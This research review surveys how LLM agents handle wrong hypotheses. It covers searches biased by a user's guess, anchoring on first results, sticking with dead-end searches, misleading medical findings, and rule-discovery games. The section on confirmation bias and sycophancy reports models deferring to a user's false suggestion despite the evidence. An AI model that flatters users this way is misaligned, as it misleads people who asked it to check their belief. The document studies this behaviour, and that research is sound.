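| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
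| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong when they searched. After the user's guess, the share of queries containing the wrong author's name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. The tool ranks documents by matching words and returns at most three, and every world has three documents that support the wrong author, so a query with that author's name can return only documents that support the guess. This is a positive test that can hardly fail, since those documents exist whether or not the guess is right. Searching for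 the title of the work alone would have given the rival author a chance to appear in the results.

Sol seldom opened counter-evidence, but in the 66 runs where it did, it never named the wrong author, so it could use the evidence once it had it. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether the two models preferred supporting evidence or just copied the user's words into the search box.

When given the wrong guess, Qwen3-Next usually retrieved counter-evidence but didn't open it. In runs where a search returned counter-evidence, the model opened it 39% of the time with the guess and 77% without. The titles and extracts in search results can name another candidate, so the model may have encountered one without looking further.

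Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened counter-evidence about as often as before, and MiniMax M2.5 did so slightly less often, but all three named the wrong author more often. An agent that has opened documents on both sides still has to decide that a firsthand record outweighs a later one. Since three documents supported each author, the user's opinion may have decided the answer.

Neither a model's maker nor its general strength predicts these results well. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy but the larger ones didn't. The two GPT-5.6 models lost the most, even though they are recent and capable.

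### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

In further runs with the wrong guess, Xiao and Yu also instructed the agent either to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen or to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the wrong guess alone.

| Model | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy | Seek evidence against: opened counter-evidence | Seek evidence against: accuracy |
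|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +20.0 | +16.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +21.0 | +21.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +4.0 | +1.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +0.5 | +11.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

For Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next, accuracy rose roughly in step with how much counter-evidence they opened, as expected if access to the evidence was the problem. Sol regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost. The instruction to read both sides helped Qwen3-Next only a little, perhaps because the instruction covers only candidates the agent has already found.

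With the instruction, GLM-5 gained 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 it had lost to the guess, even though it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. The instruction may have made GLM-5 compare the documents more carefully, or commit to an answer in some of the 22% of runs where it had declined to choose.

MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate, and Xiao and Yu don't establish why. Failing to open counter-evidence was never its main problem, since even without a guess it named the wrong author in 23% of the runs where it had opened some. The second instruction may have lowered accuracy by telling the agent to attack whatever it currently believes. If MiniMax had already settled on the right author, it would have looked for evidence against that author, and every world has three documents that provide it. The first instruction could do similar harm by sending an agent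 with the right answer to read the other side. Both explanations need to be checked against the traces.

Xiao and Yu call these results exploratory. They tested the instructions only when the user's suggestion was wrong, so simply rejecting it would also have raised accuracy. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests prompts with a similar aim in number games.

### Confirmation bias, trust or sycophancy

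Luna's and Sol's searches fit the description of confirmation bias, because they mostly retrieved evidence for the current hypothesis. The cause is less clear. The models may keep any hypothesis once they have one, treat the user as a reliable source, or defer to the user despite the evidence. Such deference is sycophancy, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes as aligning an answer with a user's beliefs even when these are illogical or false.

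Trust can be reasonable. When the user's guess was right, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. Luna therefore gained 30.5 points from a right guess and lost 43.5 from a wrong one. If $q$ is the share of guesses that are right, guesses help Luna on average when

$$30.5\,q > 43.5\,(1-q)$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 0.59. Many users would pass that mark on questions they know something about. But this user was unsure and asked for a check, and Luna's usual search could not provide one.

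To see whether the agents cling to any hypothesis, Xiao and Yu also had them state their own guess in one sentence before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was clear. This suggests that the problem comes from the user, because if merely having a hypothesis distorted the search, the agents' own guesses should have done harm too. The test is weak, though, because the names are invented, so an agent has no basis for a guess and may name someone who appears in no document, or nobody at all. Searching for such a guess wouldn't return many results that support it. A fairer test would have the agent itself propose Maren Corvane.

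Separating trust from sycophancy requires another comparison. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's opinion as possible evidence and compares its effect with that of the same opinion from a third party. It counts only the extra shift when the opinion comes from the user as sycophancy. Xiao and Yu have no third-party condition.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a comparison of this kind without search on four recent models, including Luna, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a wrong option was correct, and varied who made the claim. Models followed the user more often than an unnamed acquaintance, but they followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools even more often. The results changed little when models were told that only a private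 grader, rather than the user, would see the answer. A wish for the user's approval therefore explains little of the effect, and the models seem to give unsupported opinions too much weight as evidence.

How readily a model accepts suggestions without tools doesn't predict how it will search. In a test with both right and wrong suggestions, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When they had documents to check, a wrong guess didn't detectably reduce either model's accuracy. A model that resists suggestions can also reject correct ones. When a credible source made the suggestion, Sonnet 5 followed it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%, and some of those suggestions would have corrected a mistake. After Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, the models also accepted fewer corrections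 from credible sources.

### The first search result and earlier dead ends

An agent can also pick up a wrong hypothesis from its first page of results. In 200 other worlds, that page held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of the two relevant documents and allowed three tool calls. All nine models with enough data adopted the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first, with increases from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax.

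Opus 5, which had resisted the user's guess, adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when the wrong document came first. It never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 of those runs where it still opened the right document, but did so in 43% of the 142 where it didn't. When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the relevant documents in the prompt, order detectably affected only Qwen3-Next, by 7.5 points.

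The comparison may make active search look worse than it is. In the version without search, the model gets three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. An agent that spends its three calls on one search and the two conflicting documents has only one source for each answer and no calls left. Choosing the first source is then closer to breaking a tie than to ignoring evidence, and GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its runs.

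A third experiment tested whether agents abandon an unproductive line of search. One question asks for the organisation founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials, an invented event. One chain of four documents leads through the curator's biography to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. A second chain leads through the organising committee to a different organisation and never connects to the answer. Xiao and Yu wrote ten searches along the second chain into the agent's history, then let the agent continue. They counted the agent as having switched if at least one later search returned mostly documents from the first chain.

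A long history might distract an agent whatever it contains, so the experiment also included a neutral history of ten searches for unrelated documents, within 5% of the dead-end history's length. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The history's length and format account for 13 percentage points of the drop, and its content for the other 63.5. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead-end history than after the neutral one, and MiniMax was unaffected.

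Xiao and Yu call this a sunk-cost effect, after people's tendency to stick with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it. But they detected no difference when they described the same searches as another assistant's work. A simpler explanation is that the model continues the pattern in its input.

In another version, the tool steered the agents' first five searches towards the dead end, so they did the unproductive work themselves. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs and switched in 24 of those, so it failed more often by stopping its search than by continuing towards the dead end.

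### How far the results extend

The median document is only 17 or 18 words long, and the search tool matches words in a fixed way. A search engine that matched meaning might return both authors even for a query that names one, so the losses for Luna and Sol could be smaller in practice. Longer documents could make other failures worse, because counter-evidence is easier to miss in a long report. Fable 5 gave usable answers in 137 of 200 runs without a guess and 169 of 200 with the wrong guess, so the effect of the guess could be anywhere from a 17-point loss to a 30-point gain, depending on the missing answers.

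Another study found the first two failures in different models. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the share of answers naming a particular wrong candidate rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron when a hint favoured that candidate. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that followed the hint, eight had retrieved the page with the right answer, but only three of those had opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that followed the hint had retrieved it.

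Wrong explanations can mislead coding agents too. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) added a plausible but false account of a bug's cause to programming tasks. Some agents based their plan on it even when results from the code contradicted it, and one made a needless and incorrect change to a function. A bug report can also mislead an agent unintentionally. In one *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) case, the report emphasized how a group of servers reached agreement, although the fault was elsewhere. The agent's keyword searches then missed the faulty code, and the agent reached a coherent but wrong diagnosis.

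Agents also form wrong hypotheses on their own. In *NoteVQA* (2026), which asks questions about images from online communities, agents often adopted a wrong answer early and used later searches to support it. However, only 0.12% of web searches and 5.69% of page visits produced useful evidence, so an agent that looked for counter-evidence might not have found it.

### Misleading findings in medical cases

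In Xiao and Yu's worlds the wrong guess comes without evidence, but a doctor more often faces a genuine finding that points the wrong way. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned published case reports into sequences of findings. After each finding, a model either waited or chose one of ten diagnoses, and its first choice was final. In 318 cases, the researchers added a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version.

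One patient had hearing loss from a ball of fungus in the middle ear. The strong version added an ear-pressure test whose result suggested trapped fluid. A later tissue sample showed fungal threads, which settled the diagnosis whether or not the case included the pressure test.

When the misleading finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points compared with the weak one. Qwen3.6-27B had the largest drop. The total harm from misleading evidence may be greater, because the weak version also favoured the wrong diagnosis.

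Feng and colleagues also showed the models all the findings in separate conversations and measured the probability they gave to each diagnosis. Compared with the weak finding, the strong one initially raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11.1 to 24.6 points. After the models had seen all the evidence, 4.4 to 12.5 points of this difference remained, or 30% to 61% of the initial shift, depending on the model. Little of the shift should have remained, because reviewers had agreed that the original evidence still singled out the right diagnosis in these cases.

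Lasting belief probably explains only part of the lost accuracy. For Qwen3.6-27B, the lasting shift was 8.6 points, but the model submitted the wrong diagnosis 35 points more often. Many of those runs probably ended in premature commitment, before the decisive finding arrived. In the original cases, without added findings, Feng and colleagues blocked every diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient. Of the diagnoses a model had made too early, 33% to 51% changed from wrong to right and 2% to 6% from right to wrong. Extended reasoning didn't make models wait longer. Seven models using it answered too early in at least 94% of cases.

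The block relies on knowing when the evidence is sufficient, which a real system wouldn't know. Feng and colleagues therefore built a scaffold that retrieves notes on how to tell similar diseases apart and uses a second model call to check each proposed diagnosis against the patient's findings. With strong misleading evidence, the scaffold reduced the rate at which five models submitted the wrong target diagnosis from 27–66% to 6–16%. On a sample of the original cases, removing the notes lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points and removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0, so the added medical knowledge contributed more than the review.

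A wrong hypothesis can also pass from one agent to the next through shared notes. In *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played a paediatrician and several specialists who saw the same simulated child in turn and wrote in one medical record. The child had developed severe obsessive behaviour soon after an infection, and the agents had to judge whether the infection was the cause. Early notes shaped later judgements even when newer findings contradicted those notes. Clinicians have also seen this kind of anchoring in agent records. Hiding the early notes reduced the effect, though Moore and colleagues give no figures for this.

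They did measure the effect of changing the order of the specialists. The paediatrician's belief in an infectious cause rose significantly after a first visit to the rheumatologist, but not after a first visit to the neurologist or the psychiatrist. Each order had only three runs, and the specialists ordered different tests, so later agents didn't always see the same evidence. The simulation also used only one invented case, and real doctors dispute whether infections cause this condition. It can therefore show that earlier opinions influenced later ones, but not that they made the diagnosis worse.

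The agents changed position most reliably when someone pointed out a contradiction and required them to address it. A simulated bulletin also led most of them to change position, though it contained no new facts about the child. It reported that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised the condition as a research focus.

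## Rule-discovery games and the search for refuting evidence

In a rule-discovery game, a model forms its own guess, rather than taking a wrong one from a user as the agents in Xiao and Yu's main experiment did. The model sees an example or two that fit a hidden rule, and its first guess is usually wrong because many rules fit the same examples. The feedback can be fully reliable, because a program can check any case against the hidden rule. A test is positive if the case fits the model's guess and negative if it doesn't.

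*Failing to Falsify* (April 2026) uses number games modelled on Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle. One game starts with the numbers −1, −81, −91. They are descending, all are negative, all end in 1, and the last is the smallest. Any of these four facts may be the hidden rule. If a model guesses "descending" and the true rule is that all the numbers end in 1, the positive test −2, −5, −8 exposes the mistake. If the true rule is that the last number is the smallest, no positive test can expose the mistake, because every descending set fits that rule too. The model then needs a negative test such as 3, 7, 1, which is not descending but ends with its smallest number.

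In each turn, the model states a guess, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit the hidden rule. It gets up to 45 turns and is never told whether a guess is right. A second model turns each guess into a short program, which classifies the test as positive if the numbers fit the guess and negative if they don't. The main measure is the ratio of negative to positive tests. The researchers ran 80 games with each of 11 set-ups. They count these as 11 models, but three Qwen3 models appear twice, with reasoning on and off.

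| Set-up | Right at first guess | Right by the end | Share of wrong first guesses corrected | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 6% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 23% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 33% | 13% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 21% | 17% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 9% | 21% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 13% | 34% | 24% | 0.19 |
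| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 15% | 41% | 31% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B, reasoning | 8% | 35% | 30% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 11% | 50% | 44% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 9% | 73% | 70% | 0.66 |

The fourth column is derived from the previous two and shows whether the loop corrected anything. GPT-4o's first guess was right in nine games, and it never found the rule in the other 71, despite 45 turns of testing in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guesses were no better, but it corrected 70% of the wrong ones.

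All the set-ups ran more positive than negative tests. Those with a higher share of negative tests tended to solve more games, and this correlation was statistically significant both with and without reasoning. There are clear exceptions, such as Qwen3-14B without reasoning, which had the highest share of negative tests in the table but corrected only 6% of its wrong guesses.

A further experiment suggests why negative tests may not be enough. The researchers gave three Qwen3 reasoning models a list of candidate rules, told them that each was equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Negative testing still correlated with success, but only modestly (0.34). Qwen3-14B found the rule in 79% of these games, compared with 34% of the ordinary ones. This model may have found it harder to think of the right rule than to test it, though the comparison is loose because the two sets of games differ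 in other ways. A prompt that raised the model's share of negative tests from 47% to 66% left its success rate at 79%.

### Two prompts from psychology

The researchers borrowed two methods that had helped people with Wason's puzzle. In the Think-in-Opposites prompt, the model picks one feature of the last example and tries a set of numbers with the opposite feature. In the Dual-Goal prompt, sets that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others are called MED, and the model has to state a rule for each. Klayman and Ha note that the DAX and MED version helped people even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. People treated the two labels as separate hypotheses and looked for cases that fitted each.

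| Average success | Plain prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, averages the two prompts over only the set-ups with reasoning. In the set-ups without reasoning, the Dual-Goal prompt hurt performance. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33% to 10%, and all its remaining successes were first guesses. Models in these set-ups write only a few words per turn, so they may have had no room to work out two rules at once.

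With reasoning, the Dual-Goal prompt raised average success most on rules about signs, such as "all positive", from 14% to 72%. This may be because a model that has to describe the sets that don't fit will eventually try negative numbers. On rules about properties such as prime numbers and cubes, average success fell from 65% to 57%. Longer reasoning could explain some of the gains, since Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn under this prompt. But it can't explain Qwen3-14B's rise from 34% to 58%, because that model wrote hardly more than before.

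The prompts may also have helped for reasons other than more negative testing. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised success by 6 points with no significant change in the share of negative tests. The prompt also includes a rule for interpreting results, which is that a feature is probably irrelevant if the opposite case still fits.

### Training the habit into a model

To see whether models could learn the habit, the researchers recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, along with the reasoning behind them, and trained models to produce the same output under the plain prompt. On number games with new rules, Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64%, about as high as it had scored with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 59% when trained on the larger model's output, and to 35% when trained on its own, a gain that narrowly missed statistical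 significance.

Some of that last gain had little to do with seeking refutation. When Qwen3-8B learned from the larger model's output under the plain prompt, its success rate doubled to 44%, but its share of negative tests barely changed. It may have learned to choose more useful tests, both positive and negative.

The researchers then tried the trained models on the Blicket test, a puzzle from child psychology. Some of the objects in a room switch on a machine, and the player must work out which ones and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. After training on the number games, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, while Qwen3-8B's hardly changed. The untrained Qwen3-32B reached 86% with a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for this puzzle.

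The pattern reversed in mathematics, where the models had up to five more tries at competition problems after being told that their answer was wrong. Training on number games raised Qwen3-8B's final score on AIME 2025 from 33% to 60% (10 problems to 18) and its score on a second set from 30% to 40%. Qwen3-32B's gains were small and could be due to chance. A problem counted as solved once any attempt was right, as in the loops that Huang and colleagues ran with an answer key. The result therefore shows that the trained model repeated its mistakes less, but it is little evidence of how well the model would judge its own work.

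### Games with word categories

The number games don't measure how each guess relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues tracked this in FALSIFYBENCH (June 2026), a set of 100 games built from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested categories. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three opening examples come from a narrower one inside it, such as "vertebrate". The player's first guess is therefore likely to be too narrow, and only a negative test can refute it. The player has up to 20 turns. In each, it either proposes three items to test or guesses the rule and learns whether the guess is right.

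In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat won in seven turns. The hidden rule was "body part", and the examples were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye.

1. It guessed that the rule was specialized sense organs and tried three more unusual ones. They fitted, as they had to.
2. It tried a retina, a cochlea and a neuron, expecting the neuron to fail. The answer was no, which seemed to support the guess.
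3. It tried two unusual sense organs and a taste bud. They fitted, so familiar senses counted too.
4. It guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong.
5. It tried three ordinary sense organs, which fitted.
6. It tried a heart, a kidney and a lung. They fitted, which refuted every hypothesis about the senses.
7. It guessed "anatomical body parts", which was right.

The test in the sixth turn was decisive, but the model ran it only after learning that its guess was wrong. It would not have had that feedback in the number games. The second turn shows that a negative test can also mislead. A test passes only if all three items fit, so one item that didn't fit made the whole set fail, and the model learned nothing about organs outside the senses.

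GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games, the best result of the 12 models, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Reasoning didn't help the smallest models much. GPT-5-Nano solved 12% and Qwen3.5-9B solved 21%, both fewer than any model without reasoning. Models that used a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games, with a correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 66% to 82% of the tests by models without reasoning.

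Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed all 1,200 games individually, allowing for differences between models. By their estimates, a typical model would win about 88% of games in which it ran only negative tests and 10% of those in which it ran only positive ones. Part of this difference may come from the categories, because models ran the most positive tests on "Artifact", which was also the hardest rule to find, and the analysis didn't adjust for category. Some of the feedback was also wrong, because a second copy of the player's model judged the items, usually with 85% to 95% accuracy. These errors had no clear effect on success, but the researchers checked only one test and one guess per game, so they would have missed many of them.

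### How the guesses moved

GPT-5-Mini labelled each hypothesis as too narrow, too broad, overlapping the true rule, separate from it, or identical. For every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests. When models won a game, they usually moved to progressively broader categories, such as from sense organs to body parts. When they lost, their hypotheses more often overlapped the true rule without either containing the other, by a margin of 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat.

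One of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games shows how this can happen even when a model keeps finding refuting evidence. The rule was "artifact", and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model first guessed devices that use coils. A negative test with other electrical parts refuted this, and another with a gear, a spring and a pulley refuted "electrical components". It then guessed "tangible physical objects", which was too broad, and went on to move between hypotheses about engineering terms, syllables, the letter "o" and countable nouns. By turn 14 it had learned that a desk, a sofa and a lamp fitted the rule and that a rock, a tree and a river did not. Together these results point to man-made objects, but the model never guessed this, even though it had rejected most of its wrong hypotheses.

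At least one rule about spelling or sound appeared in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games and 98% of GLM-5's. A lost game lasts the full 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat won in 5.6 turns on average, so a lost game has many more chances to include such a rule. Models may also turn to spelling because they have run out of better ideas, in which case the spelling rules don't cause the loss.

Some strong models found the right rule but didn't submit it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, studied how models decide when to guess in a benchmark based on the card game Eleusis (February 2026). Fifteen models each played 78 rounds, trying to work out which cards a hidden rule allowed. A model lost one point for each turn it waited and two for each wrong guess, so it should guess once it is more than two-thirds sure. Most models guessed too early. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often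 right only about 20% of the time. This may overstate their overconfidence, because a round in which the model never finds the rule adds many more wrong hypotheses to the count than a quick win adds right ones. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed too late. It made only about one wrong guess every eight rounds, but it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule.

### Does reasoning lead to more negative tests?

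The number games and the word games seem to give conflicting results about reasoning. In the number games, the three Qwen3 models succeeded more often with reasoning switched on but ran a smaller share of negative tests. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 67% positive tests to 88%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best player in the number games, ran 60% positive tests. In the word games, the most successful reasoning models ran mostly negative tests, and only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive.

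Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Switching reasoning on in the same model isolates its effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, so their reasoning models may also have been larger, newer or better trained. In the number games, the strongest of the reasoning models ran the most negative tests. Both results are therefore compatible with strong models running more negative tests because of something other than reasoning.

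The rules differ as well. In the word games, a wrong guess is usually too narrow, so positive tests help very little. In the number games, a positive test can often refute a wrong guess, as when the rule is "all end in 1" and the guess is "descending". A model can therefore improve at the number games by thinking harder about which positive tests to run and what the results mean, without running more negative tests.

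The two studies also measure different things. The number games record whether the proposed numbers actually fit the guess, so if a model believes that all numbers must be prime and carelessly proposes 91, which is 7 × 13, that counts as a negative test. Models without reasoning probably make more such slips, which would inflate their figures, though nobody has checked how often this happens. The word games record whether the player meant to refute its guess, as judged by another copy of the same model. This judge can be wrong. In the lost game above, GPT-5.2-Chat tested the rule "contains the letter o" with a chair, a car and a computer. The judge called this a negative test, but the player's next message claimed that all three words contain an "o", so it had apparently expected them to fit.

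The Blicket test provides evidence against a simple link between reasoning and success. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B ran a smaller share of negative tests and solved slightly fewer puzzles (57%, against 64% with reasoning off). DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B solved 41%, compared with 78% for Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning. To settle the question, researchers would need to switch reasoning on and off in the same models in the word games and score the tests both ways.

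### Finding a hidden equation, with and without a verifier

The distinction between positive and negative tests matters little in some tasks. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei et al., 2026), agents look for a hidden equation such as A + B/C by setting the variables, reading the result and proposing an equation. Each hypothesis predicts an exact number, so almost any new setting can refute a wrong one. An agent can still choose uninformative tests, such as setting every variable to 1, which gives the same result for multiplication and division.

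The study (October 2026) tested seven models, all much older than today's best, on 174 equations with three to five variables. In the basic version, agents checked their own hypotheses against the data they had collected. In a second version, a verifier that knew the equation told them whether each hypothesis was right. A third version added guidance to change one variable at a time and then describe how the result changed. The table shows the share of equations found by agents given no worked examples.

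| Model | Checks itself | With verifier | With verifier and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.2% | 10.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3% | 8.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.0% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

In experiments by Knežević and colleagues, a perfect verifier increased the number of correct equations by at most six out of 174. Only GPT-4o and the two Qwen models gained from it consistently across different numbers of worked examples. With the verifier, Qwen2.5 32B went from 3.3 hypotheses per run to 13.7 but found only four more correct equations, because learning that a hypothesis was wrong didn't show it what to try next.

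Guidance helped most models much more, probably because it improved their data. In a sample of runs by three models, agents without guidance changed exactly one variable in 22% of their tests, compared with 92% for agents with guidance. For Qwen2.5 32B, a fixed order of steps and the advice to change one variable at a time were enough to produce the whole gain. But the benefit did not extend to equations with added constants. Without guidance, Qwen2.5 32B found 10% of the equations that had both multipliers and an added term, but it found none with guidance. Knežević and colleagues suggest that the guided procedure makes agents commit to a hypothesis too early when there are many possible equations.

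### When positive testing is reasonable

Klayman and Ha's analysis gives a reason to doubt that these results show confirmation bias, since positive tests are often the better way to refute a wrong guess. This objection applies to the number games, where the researchers assumed that the hidden rules were mostly broad and didn't record how each guess related to the rule. It is weaker for the word games, where the guesses were mostly too narrow and models that ran more positive tests refuted their hypotheses less often (a correlation of −0.94). However, Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the word games so that positive tests would usually be uninformative, which partly explains the correlation.

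Starting with a positive test is sensible because a player doesn't know in advance whether its guess is too narrow, but continuing with positive tests becomes harder to defend. Suppose a wrong guess is equally likely to be too narrow or to overlap the true rule. If it is too narrow, no positive test can refute it. If it overlaps, half of all positive tests would. The first positive test then has a 25% chance of exposing the mistake. After five positive tests that all fit, the chance that the guess merely overlaps the rule has fallen to 1 in 33, and the sixth positive test has only about a 1.5% chance of exposing the mistake. An agent whose positive tests keep fitting should therefore switch to negative tests, even if it began with no reason to prefer them. A player that runs seven positive tests for every negative one over 45 turns has probably failed to make this switch.

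Rule-discovery games leave out much of what makes open-ended work difficult. Klayman and Ha list three simplifications: the feedback contains no errors, there is exactly one correct rule, and any rule that differs from it counts as wrong. An engineer looking for a fault has unreliable measurements and may face two causes at once, and a partly right explanation can be good enough to fix the problem. Tests in the games are also quick and harmless, while an experiment in real work can take a day or break something.

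Prior knowledge also changes the task. Knežević and colleagues gave models 26 equations from science. Llama 3.3 70B found 38% of them when the variables were called A, B and C, and all of them when it saw their usual symbols and full names. With the names, it could recall the formula from training and needed the data only to confirm it. The games therefore probably understate how often a model's first guess is right in familiar fields. They give little evidence about what happens when a remembered explanation is wrong for the case at hand, which is when a refuting test would be most useful. In Xiao and Yu's document searches, telling models to look for refuting evidence helped some greatly and made one worse.

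## Experiments with hidden causes and reversed evidence

An agent needs the right rule to win a rule-discovery game, but it can sometimes repair a system with the wrong idea of what broke. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 60 simulated systems. Each has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three outside signals that act on the genes, and three readouts that depend on them. Each also has one hidden fault: a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal that never switches off. The researchers invented all the names so that models couldn't recall the answer from biology.

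An agent sees the abnormal readouts and their healthy ranges, and has a budget of 31 experiments. It can block genes, lower or raise their activity, or switch on signals, and see how the readouts respond. It must then name the faulty part and the kind of fault before it can test a repair, and it can't change this diagnosis later. The table gives average scores on the 20 medium-difficulty systems.

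| Model | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |

Every model repaired more systems than it diagnosed, but with only 20 systems tested, the margins of error are wide. Opus's true diagnosis rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 79%.

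Part of the gap between repair and diagnosis scores comes from the task. A medium system has 43 possible faults and only one is the actual fault, while several repairs may work. Agents also experiment on the faulty system, so they can come across a working repair before they have any explanation for the fault. A simple program that blocked each gene once scored 70% on repair and 10% on diagnosis.

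In one run described in the companion paper, *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), a wrong diagnosis led to a good repair. Opus 4.6 blocked genes in groups of five, found two groups that affected the abnormal readout, and then moved to single genes. After 21 experiments it concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. Blocking G012 returned every readout to normal, but the real fault was in G018, which was stuck low. *LUCA* also warns that later fixes to the simulation may change some of the figures.

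### Too little exploration, missing evidence or poor tests

Gogleva and colleagues checked several explanations for the wrong diagnoses, using 420 runs (seven models on 60 systems). Models that experimented more tended to diagnose better, with averages ranging from 7.4 experiments per run for GPT-4o to 24.1 for Opus. The pattern disappeared within each model, where accuracy was 0.26 in runs with more experiments than the model's median and 0.29 in the others. Too little exploration could still explain some of the errors, because agents may experiment longer on harder systems, which would hide the benefit of experimenting more.

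Agents usually failed to name the cause even in systems where the evidence could identify it. The researchers knew each system's wiring, so they could simulate every possible fault and every permitted intervention on a single gene or signal. In 14 systems, only the true fault would produce the starting readouts. In 39, other faults would produce similar readouts, but experiments could rule them out. In the remaining 7, at least one rival fault would survive every experiment. Accuracy was 0.31 in the 14 unambiguous systems and 0.30 in the 39. The 0.31 is surprisingly low, because an agent that knew which readouts each fault would produce could have named the cause in those 14 systems from the starting readouts alone.

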